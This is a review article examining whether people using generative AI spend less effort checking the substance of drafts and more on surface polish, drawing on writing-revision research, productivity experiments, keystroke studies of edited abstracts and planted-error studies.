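# Whether generative AI moves human effort from checking content to polishing presentation

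## Surface, substance and how effort is measured

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude produce text, computer code, images and designs from written instructions. People who use them at work write less of the product themselves and spend more of their time instructing the system, editing the result and checking it. The draft they receive usually looks finished from the start, with clean grammar, consistent headings and tidy code comments, but nobody can tell whether it is right just by looking at it. This raises the question of whether people now put their effort into making the work correct or into making it look better still. The answer also matters for human oversight of AI, meaning people's ability to notice and act on what is wrong in an AI system's work or conduct, because much of that oversight consists of judging output.

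The substance of a piece of work is what it claims or does, including its facts, reasoning, logic, function and completeness. The surface is how it looks or reads, including its wording, grammar, formatting, layout and visual finish. Examples of substance are a market report's claim that a firm's sales rose by 12%, the rounding rule in a program that calculates sales tax, a customer's ability to correct a wrong date in a mock-up of a booking app, and the choice of which rows to leave out of an average in a data analysis. In the same four pieces of work, the surface includes the smoothness of the report's sentences, the blank lines between the program's functions, the shade of blue on the app's button and the font on the analysis's chart.

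Some changes are harder to classify as surface or substance than these examples. If an analyst uses a formatting menu to start the vertical axis of a bar chart at 95 instead of 0, every number on the chart is still right, but the bar for 98 is now three times as tall as the bar for 96, and a reader in a hurry will be misled. A programmer who renames a variable from "total_with_tax" to "total" doesn't change what the program does, but a colleague who trusts the new name may later add the tax a second time. A workable test is whether a change alters what a reader would believe or what the program would do, either now or after the next person has worked on it. By that test the axis change is substance, and the variable name probably is too. Anyone who counts minutes spent on "formatting" has to decide how to classify such cases, and different decisions give different counts.

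### Surface revision and meaning revision

Researchers who study writing made a similar distinction long before generative AI. In 1981, Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte published an influential scheme that sorts changes to a text by their effect on its meaning. Guislain (1988), in *Revision*, judged it the most robust of its time. In this scheme, a surface change neither adds nor removes information. It is either formal (spelling, punctuation, tense, format) or a paraphrase that preserves the concepts. A meaning revision, or "text-base" change, adds or deletes content. Faigley and Witte called a meaning revision a macrostructure change if it would affect a summary of the text and a microstructure change if it would not.

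In a report on a clinic, correcting "recieved" is a formal change, and turning "the clinic treated 400 patients in May" into "in May the clinic treated 400 patients" is paraphrase. Adding that half of the patients were children changes the microstructure, and reversing the report's advice to open a second clinic changes the macrostructure. The line between surface and meaning is not always clear, because the list of formal changes includes modality, the grammar of words like "may" and "must". Changing "the drug may reduce pain" to "the drug reduces pain" is therefore on the list of surface changes, even though it alters a medical claim and so counts as a change of meaning under the definition.

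Current work still distinguishes surface from substance. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) surveys research on why writers make the edits they make. It describes a common scheme in which repairs to fluency and formatting count as surface edits, while elaboration, simplification and verification count as changes of meaning. In that scheme, verification means correcting a factual error or adding a citation. The sense that matters for oversight is broader and covers any act that tests whether the substance is right, such as looking up a source, running code or redoing a calculation. A person who looks up nine figures and finds them all correct has done a good deal of verification but made no edits, so any method that infers effort from edits will miss that work.

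Faigley and Witte also compared six inexperienced student writers, six advanced students and six expert adults. The inexperienced students made mostly surface changes. The experts made fewer changes than the advanced students, so making few changes is not a sign of carelessness. Groups of six are too small to prove much, but other studies in Guislain's review had similar results. In 1980, Lillian Bridwell had 100 pupils in their last year of school write and then revise an essay, and 57% of their changes were at the surface and word level. The same year, Nancy Sommers compared twenty college freshmen with twenty experienced writers and concluded that the freshmen assumed "the meaning to be communicated is already there, already finished". They were wrong about their own half-formed drafts, and writers are somewhat more likely to make the same assumption about an AI draft that looks complete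 from the start.

### The word processor as a precedent

Word processors also made surface work easier. In the 1980s many teachers hoped that students who no longer had to recopy their drafts by hand would use the time to rethink them. Nichols (1986) began *Word Processing and Basic Writers* with some of that hope. The study observed five of the least skilled entering writers at Ohio State University as they composed once with pen and paper and then, seven to ten days later, on a word processor, thinking aloud throughout. On the computer they tended to make more edits, produce more words and finish sooner, but they voiced fewer assessments of their own text. One student, Gary, went from 18 edits to 49 and from 14 revisions to 3, and said using the computer was "so much easier". All five used the computer second and on a different topic, so practice or the topic may account for some of these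 differences.

Giltrow's *Computers in Composition* gathered similar results from research published between 1983 and 1988. Collier found in 1983 that writers using computers revised more than writers using pen and paper, but that their revisions were small and superficial. The pen-and-paper writers were more likely to rework their texts above the level of the sentence. Blum and Cohen described rambling papers whose writers had revised only surface features, and Hult found that composing on a computer encouraged clean-up and rewording.

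Other results do not fit. In *Revision and writing quality of seventh graders*, pupils using word processors and pupils writing by hand did not differ significantly in how many revisions they made or in the share that were high-level. Li, who logged every keystroke on the computer and had writers think aloud in both media, found the reverse of Collier's pattern. Writers using the word processor revised more often at the level of discourse and evaluated their text more extensively. Hartley concluded in *Psychology, Writing and Computers* that, despite numerous studies, it was still not obvious whether word processors affected the amount or quality of revision. For technical writing, *The Effect of the Word Processor and the Style Checker on Revision* (1990) described the literature as inconclusive because it was largely anecdotal and flawed in method.

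The finished essays, meanwhile, came out better on average. Bangert-Drowns (1993), in *The Word Processor as an Instructional Tool*, pooled 32 studies and found that word processing improved the quality of student writing. Goldberg, Russell and Cook (2003), in *The Effect of Computers on Student Writing*, found longer and better work on computers in studies from 1992 to 2002. Their six studies of revision gave mixed results. (Eyman and Reilly, in *Revising with Word Processing/Technology/Document Design*, cite the same analysis as evidence that students on computers made more changes in every study, which is tidier than what Goldberg and colleagues report in their own abstract.)

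This precedent is weaker than it looks. Easier editing led to many more small changes in some groups of students but not in others, and students writing by hand already revised mostly at the surface (57% in Bridwell's study). Dave and Russell surveyed 112 undergraduates who were thoroughly used to computers and still found mainly local revision. How people understand revision may matter more than the tool they use. Eyman and Reilly describe a study of twelfth-graders who concentrated on surface errors, strongly influenced by a teacher whose main criterion was correctness.

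Unlike generative AI, word processors also left users to think of every sentence themselves, so those users' behaviour is poor evidence on whether people check facts that they did not supply. Hartley's review reports that writers find it harder to detect problems in their own texts than in other people's. This gives some reason for optimism, because people who edit an AI draft are checking text they did not write.

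### Three claims that need different evidence

The complaint that people now polish instead of checking runs together three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

Reallocation is a change in the share of effort that people give to surface and to substance. To show it, a researcher needs time broken down by activity, with and without AI, on comparable tasks, and also needs the total times, because shares alone mislead. Suppose an analyst used to spend 180 minutes writing a report, 60 checking it and 20 formatting it. With an AI draft, the analyst spends no time writing, still spends 60 minutes checking and now spends 40 formatting. Formatting rises from 8% of the work to 40%, and checking rises from 23% to 60% even though the analyst spends the same time on it as before.

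Reduction is a fall in total verification, whether people spend the freed time on something else or stop earlier. To show it, a study has to measure verification in absolute terms, in minutes or, better, in the number of claims people tested, and has to include the tests they make while drafting.

Weaker detection means people spend as long checking as before but catch fewer errors. A researcher can show this only by knowing where the errors are and recording how long people spend checking.

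The damage can vary greatly, as a made-up example shows. A report contains 40 claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, so it has two errors on average. Each claim takes five minutes to check, and the example assumes for now that a check always shows whether the claim is right. Someone with an hour can check 12 random claims. Those contain 0.6 errors on average, so correcting those errors leaves an average of 1.4 in the report.

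| How the hour goes | Claims checked | Expected errors left | Chance that no error is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 minutes on checking | 12 | 1.4 | 24% |
| 40 minutes on checking, 20 on formatting | 8 | 1.6 | 19% |
| All 60 minutes on checking, but the checker notices only half of the errors | 12 | 1.7 | 18% |
| No checking | 0 | 2.0 | 13% |

Moving a third of the hour from checking to formatting means catching 0.2 fewer errors, and skipping the check entirely means catching 0.6 fewer. A checker who spends the full hour checking but notices only half of the errors they come across catches 0.3 fewer. That is a larger loss than the one from twenty minutes of formatting, and it would not show up in a record of how the time was spent.

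It makes no difference to a report's reader whether the writer stopped checking to work on fonts or to take a break, because the same errors remain. The difference matters for the remedy, since a writer who is polishing could put that time back into checking, while one who has stopped working needs a reason to start again.

The arithmetic also assumes that people choose claims to check at random, which good checkers don't do. If both errors were among the ten claims that contain figures, a checker who started with those would find both in fifty minutes, or leave an average of 0.4 errors after forty. A report can also have few errors without having been checked well. If AI drafts had errors in 3% of claims and human drafts in 5%, an unchecked AI report would contain an average of 1.2 errors, fewer than the 1.4 left in the human report after an hour of checking.

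### What each measure misses

Asking people how they spent their time is the cheapest method, and it can cover work that can't be reproduced in a laboratory. Giltrow's review, which groups results by method, shows its weakness. Students who answered questionnaires said that the computer had improved their writing, while researchers who analysed the texts tended to find superficial revision. Self-reports can still be informative. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) developed a 13-item questionnaire on how far people scrutinise AI output, using six studies with 1,341 participants. In the last study, people with higher scores verified output more often and in more varied ways, and judged more accurately whether a chatbot's statements were true. The score ranks people by habit but doesn't measure how long anyone spent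 checking a particular report.

Researchers have used keystroke logs to study people editing AI-written scientific abstracts. The logs record insertions, deletions and pauses, but miss whatever happens away from the keyboard, such as reading, phoning a colleague or comparing a figure with a printed source. Raw counts are also hard to interpret. In *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units*, Tian, Potter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a writer who changes "in a week" to "in a few weeks", a single decision that software may record as an insertion and a replacement. Their software found 2,067 insertions, deletions, replacements and moves in 113 pairs of student drafts, and trained annotators had to judge which neighbouring operations belonged together. Tian and colleagues worked from finished drafts, but they point out that keystroke data pose the same problem.

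Edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, has a worse flaw because it doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Changing "the drug is safe" to "the drug is not safe" takes four insertions, while reordering a paragraph can take hundreds of edits without changing any facts. Lan and colleagues point out that this kind of string comparison works only on the surface of the text and often groups together edits that differ in meaning.

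Eye trackers, which researchers have used to study programmers working with AI assistants, record reading that keystroke logs miss. But the recording looks similar whether a programmer spends ten seconds looking at a line to test its logic or while thinking about something else. Chat logs preserve what people asked for, and a request to shorten a paragraph is easy to tell from a request for a source. However, they omit work done outside the chat window, so someone who copies the answer into a document and spends an hour checking it there leaves the same log as someone who sends it off unread.

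Planting errors and counting how many of them participants catch is the only one of these methods that measures detection directly. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones an AI makes unprompted, and participants who sense a test will look harder than they would at work. Studies also have to count false alarms, because a person who flags everything catches every error. If a study doesn't record time, a low catch rate is ambiguous, since the participant may have looked carefully and missed the errors or may hardly have looked. Few single measures can support even one of the three claims, but studies that pair planted errors with a record of time spent on each activity can separate all three.

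### Why effort might move

One proposed cause is that people who wrote their own drafts checked facts as they went. Someone who has to type last year's revenue into a sentence must first find the figure, and may notice in the process that it belongs to the wrong year. Guislain reports a related idea from Witte, that writers revise a "pre-text", a plan or sentence still in the head, before writing anything down. An editor who starts from an AI draft can skip both the search and the mental revision. Nobody counted these incidental checks as checking, which makes this cause hard to test. If it is strong, total checking falls even among people who spend as long as ever on what they call checking.

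Polish used to signal care. When a clean, well-laid-out report took hours of work, a reader could reasonably guess that whoever had fixed the commas had also looked at the figures. AI can now supply the layout with almost no effort, so readers no longer have that reason to make the guess, though they may keep making it out of habit.

The fluency effect is the tendency to judge something truer or better because it is easy to read, and it can affect editors as well as readers. Lau and colleagues place fluency within the heuristic-systematic model, a psychological theory that people judge information either by following simple cues, such as smooth language or apparent expertise, or by putting effort into weighing the content. They make that effort only when they have enough motivation and ability. Fluent AI text supplies such a cue, so the reader feels less need to question what it says.

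Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and miss its errors. Lau and colleagues define it more narrowly, as systematically favouring AI output over contradictory information from sources that are not automated. It is easily confused with the fluency effect because AI text is both automated and fluent, but experiments can separate the two. Researchers can isolate the effect of the supposed source on scrutiny by giving everyone the same text and telling half of the readers that a person wrote it. They can isolate the effect of fluency by keeping the label the same and roughening the prose. Both tendencies should lead readers to miss more errors, and to check less when they never doubt the text. People who distrust machines, however, might scrutinise a text more if they know a machine wrote it.

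The last explanation does not depend on bias. Surface flaws are visible and take seconds to fix, whereas a wrong figure looks like a right one, and finding it means checking a source outside the document. In Bridwell's model of revision, which Guislain reproduces, a writer rereads the text, senses that something is off, and only then decides whether to change it. A false sentence that reads smoothly does not trigger that sense the way a crooked heading does. Software can draw still more attention to the surface. Eyman and Reilly cite several studies in which relying on spelling and grammar checkers led students to correct surface errors at the expense of deeper revision.

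Of all the proposed causes, this one predicts most directly that effort will shift from checking to polishing, but AI could reverse the effect. A draft without spelling mistakes or crooked headings leaves its editor few easy flaws to fix, which should free time for the harder ones. The remaining surface work, however, is mostly a matter of taste, such as choosing a warmer tone or a different colour, and has no obvious stopping point.

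## Professional writing with ChatGPT: the 2023 experiment

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an early and widely cited experiment on professional writing. Most participants with a finished-looking draft stopped improving it within minutes, although one might expect them to continue for as long as they were paid if polishing has no obvious stopping point. The experiment used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which is now several generations old. The results are still worth examining in detail because one of the headline findings was that ChatGPT shifts writers' time towards editing, while other measures in the same experiment showed very little editing.

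### Design and main results

Noy and Zhang, two economists at MIT, recruited 444 college-educated marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources professionals and managers (453 in the version published in *Science* in July 2023). They registered the design before collecting data. Each participant did two 20- to 30-minute writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report, an analysis plan or a delicate email.

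Between the two tasks, a random half of the participants signed up for ChatGPT, received some guidance and learned that they could use it on the second task. The other half, the control group, signed up for Overleaf, an editor for technical documents, so that both groups had the same hassle. About 80% of the ChatGPT group used ChatGPT on the second task, but so did 10–20% of the control group, so the comparison probably understates the effect of using it.

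Three experienced professionals from the writer's occupation graded each text from 1 to 7 without knowing whether the writer had used ChatGPT. They agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.44 between two graders of the same text. Participants could more than double their $10 base pay with bonuses for good grades.

On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group took 17. The average grade was 3.8 in the control group and 4.5 in the ChatGPT group, a gain of 0.45 standard deviations. With ChatGPT, people who had done badly on the first task worked faster and got higher grades, while those who had done well kept their grades and saved time.

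### Where the minutes went

After each task, participants reported how they had split their time between brainstorming, writing a rough draft and editing. Without ChatGPT, they spent about 25% of their time brainstorming, 50% drafting and 25% editing. With it, the share spent drafting fell by more than half and the share spent editing more than doubled. The working paper's abstract describes a shift "towards idea-generation and editing and away from rough-drafting".

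The change is much smaller in minutes. Editing rose from about 7 minutes (a quarter of 27) to about 9 (slightly more than half of 17), while drafting fell from over 13 minutes to about 4. On these figures, people used roughly a fifth of the drafting time they saved to edit more, and the rest let them finish sooner.

Even the 9-minute figure is unreliable, because multiplying an average share by an average time doesn't necessarily give the average number of minutes. Suppose one person works for 30 minutes and spends 20% of them editing, while another works for 4 minutes and spends 80% editing. Their average time is 17 minutes and their average share is 50%, and multiplying the two gives 8.5 minutes. But they edited for 6 minutes and 3.2 minutes, an average of 4.6. The experiment could easily have produced the same kind of overestimate, since someone who pastes in an answer and tidies it up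 has a short total time and a high editing share.

The other measures suggest even less editing. In the working paper, 68% of the ChatGPT group said they submitted ChatGPT's first output unedited. Noy and Zhang also saved a snapshot of each participant's text every minute, and found that people in the ChatGPT group were active for an average of only 3 minutes after a large block of text appeared.

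The 68% figure is hard to reconcile with the report that people spent over 50% of their time editing on average. If 68% of people spent no time editing, that average could not exceed 32%, even if everyone else did nothing but edit.

The *Science* version replaces the 68% with new figures. Noy and Zhang report that 33% submitted the output unedited and 53% edited it first. An average editing share of one half is barely possible with these figures, since the people who edited would have had to spend about 94% of their time on it if nobody else did any editing. The main text of this version omits the time split. The new figures don't imply much more work on the text. People who said they had edited were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting, and most of them for no more than two. Noy and Zhang judged most of this editing superficial, such as changing a placeholder or rearranging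 a sentence.

Self-reports and snapshots can disagree even when participants answer honestly. The question about time had no category for writing prompts or reading answers, so a participant who spent six minutes asking ChatGPT for a friendlier version of an email may well have called that editing, even though all of it happened before the text reached the answer box. The snapshots, like keystroke logs, miss reading and any checking done in another window. The self-reports therefore probably count too much as editing and the snapshots too little. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a trial on scientific abstracts, avoids part of the problem by having authors make all their edits in one interface.

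A later experiment also suggests that people use the word "editing" loosely. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI and, on another day, a second one with ChatGPT 3.5. Reported drafting time was 68.6% lower on the second day, and reported editing time was higher in all three experimental groups. Two of those groups had instructions to leave the editing to ChatGPT and only accept or reject what it produced, so much of the "editing" in those two groups was probably reading and approving. (The AI task always came second, so practice may explain some of the changes.)

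### Whether leaving the text alone was a mistake

Judging by the grades, participants lost nothing by submitting ChatGPT's text unedited. People who stayed active for longer after pasting did not get better grades. This is weak evidence on its own, since people with worse drafts may have worked on them for longer, which would hide any benefit of editing. But Noy and Zhang also had the graders mark raw ChatGPT output, and the participants' submissions scored no higher, even among participants who were offered an extra $3 for a grade of 6 or 7.

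The graders scored only quality, and nobody counted factual errors. Content had its own grade, which rose about as much as the grade for writing, but a grader can find a press release relevant and well argued without knowing whether its claims are true. The tasks called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic prose and didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Noy and Zhang explain that requiring precise facts would have made the tasks feel artificial or, if the tasks involved open-ended research, made the answers cost too much to check. In *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, Winn (2023) quotes Noy as saying that the speed gains may be smaller in real work "because you need to spend time fact-checking and writing the prompts".

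The experiment is weak evidence that people neglect checking. Total time fell sharply and time spent editing may have risen slightly, but nobody measured how much the control group verified, so the experiment can't show that verification fell. A delicate email to imaginary staff may also contain hardly anything to verify. Because grades were the only reward and further work brought no gain, it was sensible for participants to stop early.

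### Newer models and real applications

The closest successor, Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), covers much stronger models. Merali gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either no AI or one of 13 language models. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable piece of work and another $15 if expert graders gave it at least 5 out of 7. On tasks consisting of analysis and writing, the average grade was 3.5 without AI and 4.3 with it.

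Each year of progress in the models cut the time people took by about 8%, but the quality of their submissions stayed at about 4.35 whichever model they used. Merali also had the models' own answers graded. The weaker models' answers scored about 3.3 to 3.7, so people improved on them. The strongest models' answers scored about 5 to 6, well above what people submitted with those models' help.

Merali concludes that participants made the best answers worse. That may be right, but the averages would look the same if many people had not used the answers. If a third of participants submitted a grade-6 answer untouched and the rest wrote their own at grade 3.5, the average would be 4.3 even though nobody had made an answer worse. Poor prompts could have a similar effect. Merali did not measure editing time separately, so we can't tell which explanation is correct. Like the 2023 trial, the experiment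 relied on grades from expert readers and did not count errors.

The best large record of editing time comes from real job applications. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term work that added a one-click AI cover letter writer in April 2023. The site recorded when a worker clicked the button and when they submitted the application. Workers submitted over 75% of the AI-written letters within a minute of the click and took five minutes or more on about 5%. The average was 1.18 minutes. These times include everything workers did between the click and the submission, so if anything they overstate the time spent editing.

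These letters contained claims that someone could have checked. In one letter of about 140 words, written with the tool, the applicant claims more than seven years of experience, says they have looked at the employer's link and promises a method that "works on the demo site". A minute is enough to read such a letter, but hardly enough to test the method. The timestamps can't show whether this applicant had tested it.

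Unlike in Noy and Zhang's experiment, spending more time was associated with better results. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a letter, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, against an average of only 0.44%. Cui and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect. Another possible explanation is that people spend longer on applications for jobs that suit them. Workers who had written more closely tailored letters before the tool was available also spent longer editing its drafts, though the gap in editing time between the strongest and weakest writers was well under a minute.

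People do not always finish early when AI saves them time. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students had 35 minutes to learn about a topic, and most used all of it with or without AI. Those with AI spent 5.3 percentage points less of their time on writing activities and 4.4 points more, or about a minute and a half, on reading and searching. Editing was the only writing activity whose share of their time grew. At least some of the freed time therefore went to substance, though reading to learn is different from checking a draft. Across whole jobs, the mix of work may change little. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which knowledge workers saved time without any detectable change in their mix of tasks.

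A short review can make an AI draft more accurate when accuracy matters and the editor knows the subject. *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials* compared ways of producing patient information on jaw-joint disorders. Clinicians took an average of 18.5 minutes to rewrite a text themselves and 5.1 minutes to review an AI draft, and their review made the drafts as accurate as the texts clinicians wrote alone. Their review time was not much longer than the 3.3 minutes of editing in Noy and Zhang's experiment, so a short editing time does not by itself mean the checking was careless.

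Experts writing a larger document under their own names may put in far more work. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), 13 authors took a partly AI-drafted climate change report through 104 versions and logged about 46.5 hours in the writing tool. The number of references rose from 26 in the AI draft to 79, then fell to 67 in the final version. Changes on that scale go well beyond polishing, though the study had no comparison group without AI, and the reference counts don't show how many of the draft's original claims anyone checked.

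## Editing AI-written and human-written scientific abstracts

Most studies of people editing AI drafts have no human-written drafts for comparison. *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, a trial that Sanchaita Hazra and three colleagues posted in November 2025 and published in March 2026, had people edit both human-written and AI-written summaries of the same research papers, and logged every keystroke. When people didn't know who had written the summaries, they edited the AI ones less. The trial did not measure checking, so it does not show whether they also checked the AI summaries less. Studies that planted errors in machine-written text provide better evidence on that.

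### The trial

Hazra and colleagues chose 45 papers published in 2024 at leading computer science conferences. They had GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, extract about 1,000 words of key sentences from each paper and write a second abstract from them. The researchers checked the extracts by hand for accuracy.

The study recruited 300 people with a background in computer science through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept the data from 297. About 80% were students. Each person edited three abstracts, with the extract beside the editing window so they could check any sentence against it. The software blocked copying to stop people from handing the job to a chatbot. Each person was randomly assigned human or AI text, and was randomly either told or not told which it was.

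Everyone earned $15, plus another $15 if one of their three abstracts, picked at random, was accepted by at least two of three reviewers. The 159 reviewers, mostly graduate students, did not know the source. They compared each edited abstract with the published one and scored from 0 to 100 how well the edited version did justice to the research. A score above 50 counted as acceptance.

| Text and label | Mean edit distance (characters) | Accepted |
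|---|---|---|
| Human-written, source hidden | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written, source disclosed | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-written, source hidden | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-written, source disclosed | 211 | 77.3% |

With the source hidden, people changed 65 fewer characters in AI text than in human text (p = 0.038). Learning that a human-written abstract was human-written cut editing by 62 characters (p = 0.045). The other two differences could easily be chance. Disclosure cut the editing of AI text by 35 characters (p = 0.18), and the gap between the two disclosed groups was 37 (p = 0.14). (The paper's conclusion says that AI abstracts received more extensive edits when their source was disclosed, but its own averages show a fall.)

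Even the two significant results are fragile. Both p-values are just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the tests treat each person's three edited abstracts as independent, although people differ greatly in how much they edit. The standard deviations are about as large as the averages or larger, so a few heavy editors strongly influence the results. Hazra and colleagues also conclude that disclosure mainly affects human text, but the difference between the two drops is too uncertain to establish this. The drops, 62 and 35 characters, differ by 27, with a standard error of about 40 based on the published standard deviations.

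### Readability and expertise

When the source was hidden, people rated the AI abstracts as more readable, at 73 out of 100 against 68 for the human ones. They made fewer changes to abstracts they found readable, whether AI or a human had written them. They were also slightly more confident that reviewers would accept their edited AI abstracts, but this difference shrank by about half when Hazra and colleagues controlled for perceived readability. Reviewers accepted the edited AI abstracts no more often than the human ones. This looks like a small fluency effect, but people rated readability after editing, and someone who had changed little might call a text readable to justify it.

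Editors with doctorates showed the opposite pattern, changing AI text more than human text. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experience helps people see past fluent prose. That is plausible, but the trial had few such editors, and they may just have had firmer views on how an abstract should sound. Faigley and Witte also found that more editing isn't a reliable sign of expertise.

None of the differences in acceptance is statistically significant. The largest, between AI text with and without disclosure, has a p-value of 0.08. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the amount of editing partly explains this difference, but heavier editing was associated with acceptance, and the disclosed group edited less yet had the higher acceptance rate. That group may have chosen its edits better, or the difference may be due to chance.

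The scoring rule casts doubt on the link between editing and acceptance. Reviewers gave a score of 50 when they judged two abstracts equally good, and an abstract was accepted only if it scored above 50. An unedited human-written abstract was compared with an identical text, so a reviewer who scored the two as equal would have rejected it.

Many of the edits were clearly superficial. In Hazra and colleagues' examples, editors changed "issues" to "challenges", "circumvents" to "overcomes" and "auto-encoders" to "autoencoders". Other edits are harder to classify. One editor of a human-written abstract replaced "overwrite" with "directly modify" in a sentence about how a 3D modelling method treats its data. The new wording is smoother but omits that the old values are gone. Most of the AI text remained recognisable after editing, and a commercial detector still classified about four in five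 of the edited AI abstracts as AI-written.

### From keystrokes to bursts

Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, returned to the keystroke logs to see what kinds of changes people had made. The team included all four researchers from the original trial and used the same data, so the study is not a replication. They dropped 22 of the 891 editing sessions because the editor seemed to have used AI, which left 869 logs and about 236,000 edits.

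They first grouped the edits into bursts, meaning runs of work on one part of the text. A new burst began when the editor paused for more than two seconds or moved the cursor a long way, with some repairs for cases such as a pause in the middle of a word. This produced 3,941 bursts, or between four and five per abstract. The researchers then described each burst by twelve numbers covering its pauses, the movement of the cursor, the mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions, and whether the change affected a word, a phrase or at least a sentence. A clustering program sorted the bursts into sixteen types by these numbers, and the researchers named the types and grouped them into four families:

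- Expansion (28% of bursts) mainly adds text, such as a new clause about the method.
- Pruning (23%) mainly removes it.
- Substitution (30%) replaces words or phrases in place.
- Restructuring (19%) reworks a sentence or more with a mixture of operations.

Editors with at most a bachelor's degree used the four families of edits in fairly similar proportions on AI and human text. Those with a master's degree or more, who supplied 37% of the data, changed their approach when they learned the text's source. For AI text, disclosure cut restructuring by 16.1 percentage points and raised substitution by 18.8. Da Silva and colleagues interpret this as stigma, with these editors unwilling to do deeper work on a text once they know a machine wrote it.

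The figures for human text make that explanation less convincing.

| Editors with a master's degree or more | Restructuring | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| AI text, source hidden | 38.1% | 22.5% |
| AI text, source disclosed | 22.0% | 41.3% |
| Human text, source hidden | 25.1% | 35.6% |
| Human text, source disclosed | 36.2% | 18.0% |

When these editors knew a text was AI-written, they treated it much as others had treated unlabelled human text. Editors gave labelled human text nearly the same treatment as unlabelled AI text. Stigma could explain why the label changed how they edited AI text, but not why educated editors restructured unlabelled AI text so much more than unlabelled human text. Each row probably covers fewer than thirty people, so a few with strong habits could produce much of the pattern. In six short interviews after the original trial, an editor who knew the text was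 AI-written talked about reorganising it into logical paragraphs, the kind of work that disclosure supposedly discouraged.

Da Silva and colleagues also measured writing quality and found that, before editing, the AI abstracts scored better than the human-written ones on sentence structure and on making clear who did what, but worse on coherence. Editing narrowed the average coherence gap from 0.25 to 0.18 on a standardised scale. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not improve coherence either when the researchers had them edit the same abstracts, so human laziness is probably not the main reason the gap remained.

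The coherence score also covers only part of what "coherence" usually means. It depends on features such as whether neighbouring sentences repeat content words, whether they keep the same grammatical subject and whether new words come late in the sentence. An abstract could therefore score well even if it reported the wrong result throughout.

### What fewer edits can and can't show

None of the twelve numbers that describe a burst measures meaning. Moving the main result to the front of an abstract counts as restructuring, though the editor may not have checked anything. If the editor consults the extract and corrects a program's speedup from 21 times to 12 times, that counts as substitution. The move from restructuring to substitution could therefore mean that editors did less serious work on AI text, or that they paid closer attention to individual facts. One interviewed editor who knew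 the text was AI-written reported "the habit of double-checking because LLMs hallucinate".

Light editing may also have been the right response to smoother prose. Edit distance was about a fifth lower for unlabelled AI text than for unlabelled human text, as it would be if the AI abstracts had a fifth fewer awkward phrases and people fixed the same share of them in both. Hazra and colleagues provide some evidence against this simple account, since they found almost no tendency for particular abstracts to attract more editing than others. Da Silva and colleagues did find the largest improvements where the writing had scored worst. But even haphazard rewriting tends to raise very low scores and lower very high ones, so this doesn't show that editors were good at finding what needed work.

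The data don't strictly support any of the three claims about reallocation, reduction and weaker detection. Neither paper measures how people divided their time between wording and checking, and neither tests whether editors catch known errors. The trial comes closest to supporting reduction, since people edited unlabelled AI text less, but edit distance doesn't capture checks that find nothing wrong.

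In the logs, the typical burst lasted 16 seconds, and the typical pause before one lasted 34. Participants must have spent some of that pause time reading the abstract or the extract, and some of it idle. Much shorter pauses with AI text would be a modest sign of less checking.

### What editors catch when the errors are known

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors would correct errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates, a medical information service, reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to address the errors adequately, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited.

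Those figures imply that some doctors edited a faulty draft without fixing its error. If the ranges apply to each of the four drafts, 7 to 9 doctors sent each draft untouched, so 4 to 8 edited it but left the error in. This is about the closest the planted-error evidence comes to supporting the complaint about polishing. But these doctors may have been adding useful medical advice rather than adjusting the tone, and without human-written drafts for comparison, we can't say that AI made them less careful.

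Professional translators did better, though not by a wide margin. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 serious errors, such as a missing "no", swapped numbers and corrupted acronyms, in machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. The translators had the English original in the next column. Six of them worked without help and corrected 44% of the planted errors. Three other groups of six saw highlights on words that might be wrong and corrected 60% to 63%.

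Errors that looked odd were generally easier to correct. The unaided translators corrected a literally translated video game title 83% of the time, but never corrected three of the four wrong acronyms. The pattern isn't perfect, since they fixed one wrong number 67% of the time and a pair of swapped numbers only 17%. It is also unclear how much the highlights helped. One group corrected a wrong acronym more than half the time even though the acronym wasn't highlighted for them, which suggests the groups differed in skill or alertness.

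Sarti and colleagues also had professional annotators mark the errors in a sample of the translations before and after editing, which allows an unusually direct comparison of changes in accuracy and presentation. For the unaided translators, accuracy errors fell by 38% across the two languages, while errors in grammar, spelling, punctuation and style fell by 23%. Among errors the annotators rated as major, however, accuracy errors fell by 45% and the others by 69%. These are net figures, so they include any errors the translators introduced. They do not show translators neglecting meaning for polish, but translators are trained to compare a text with its source, and the older translation system that produced these drafts left plenty of rough prose to fix.

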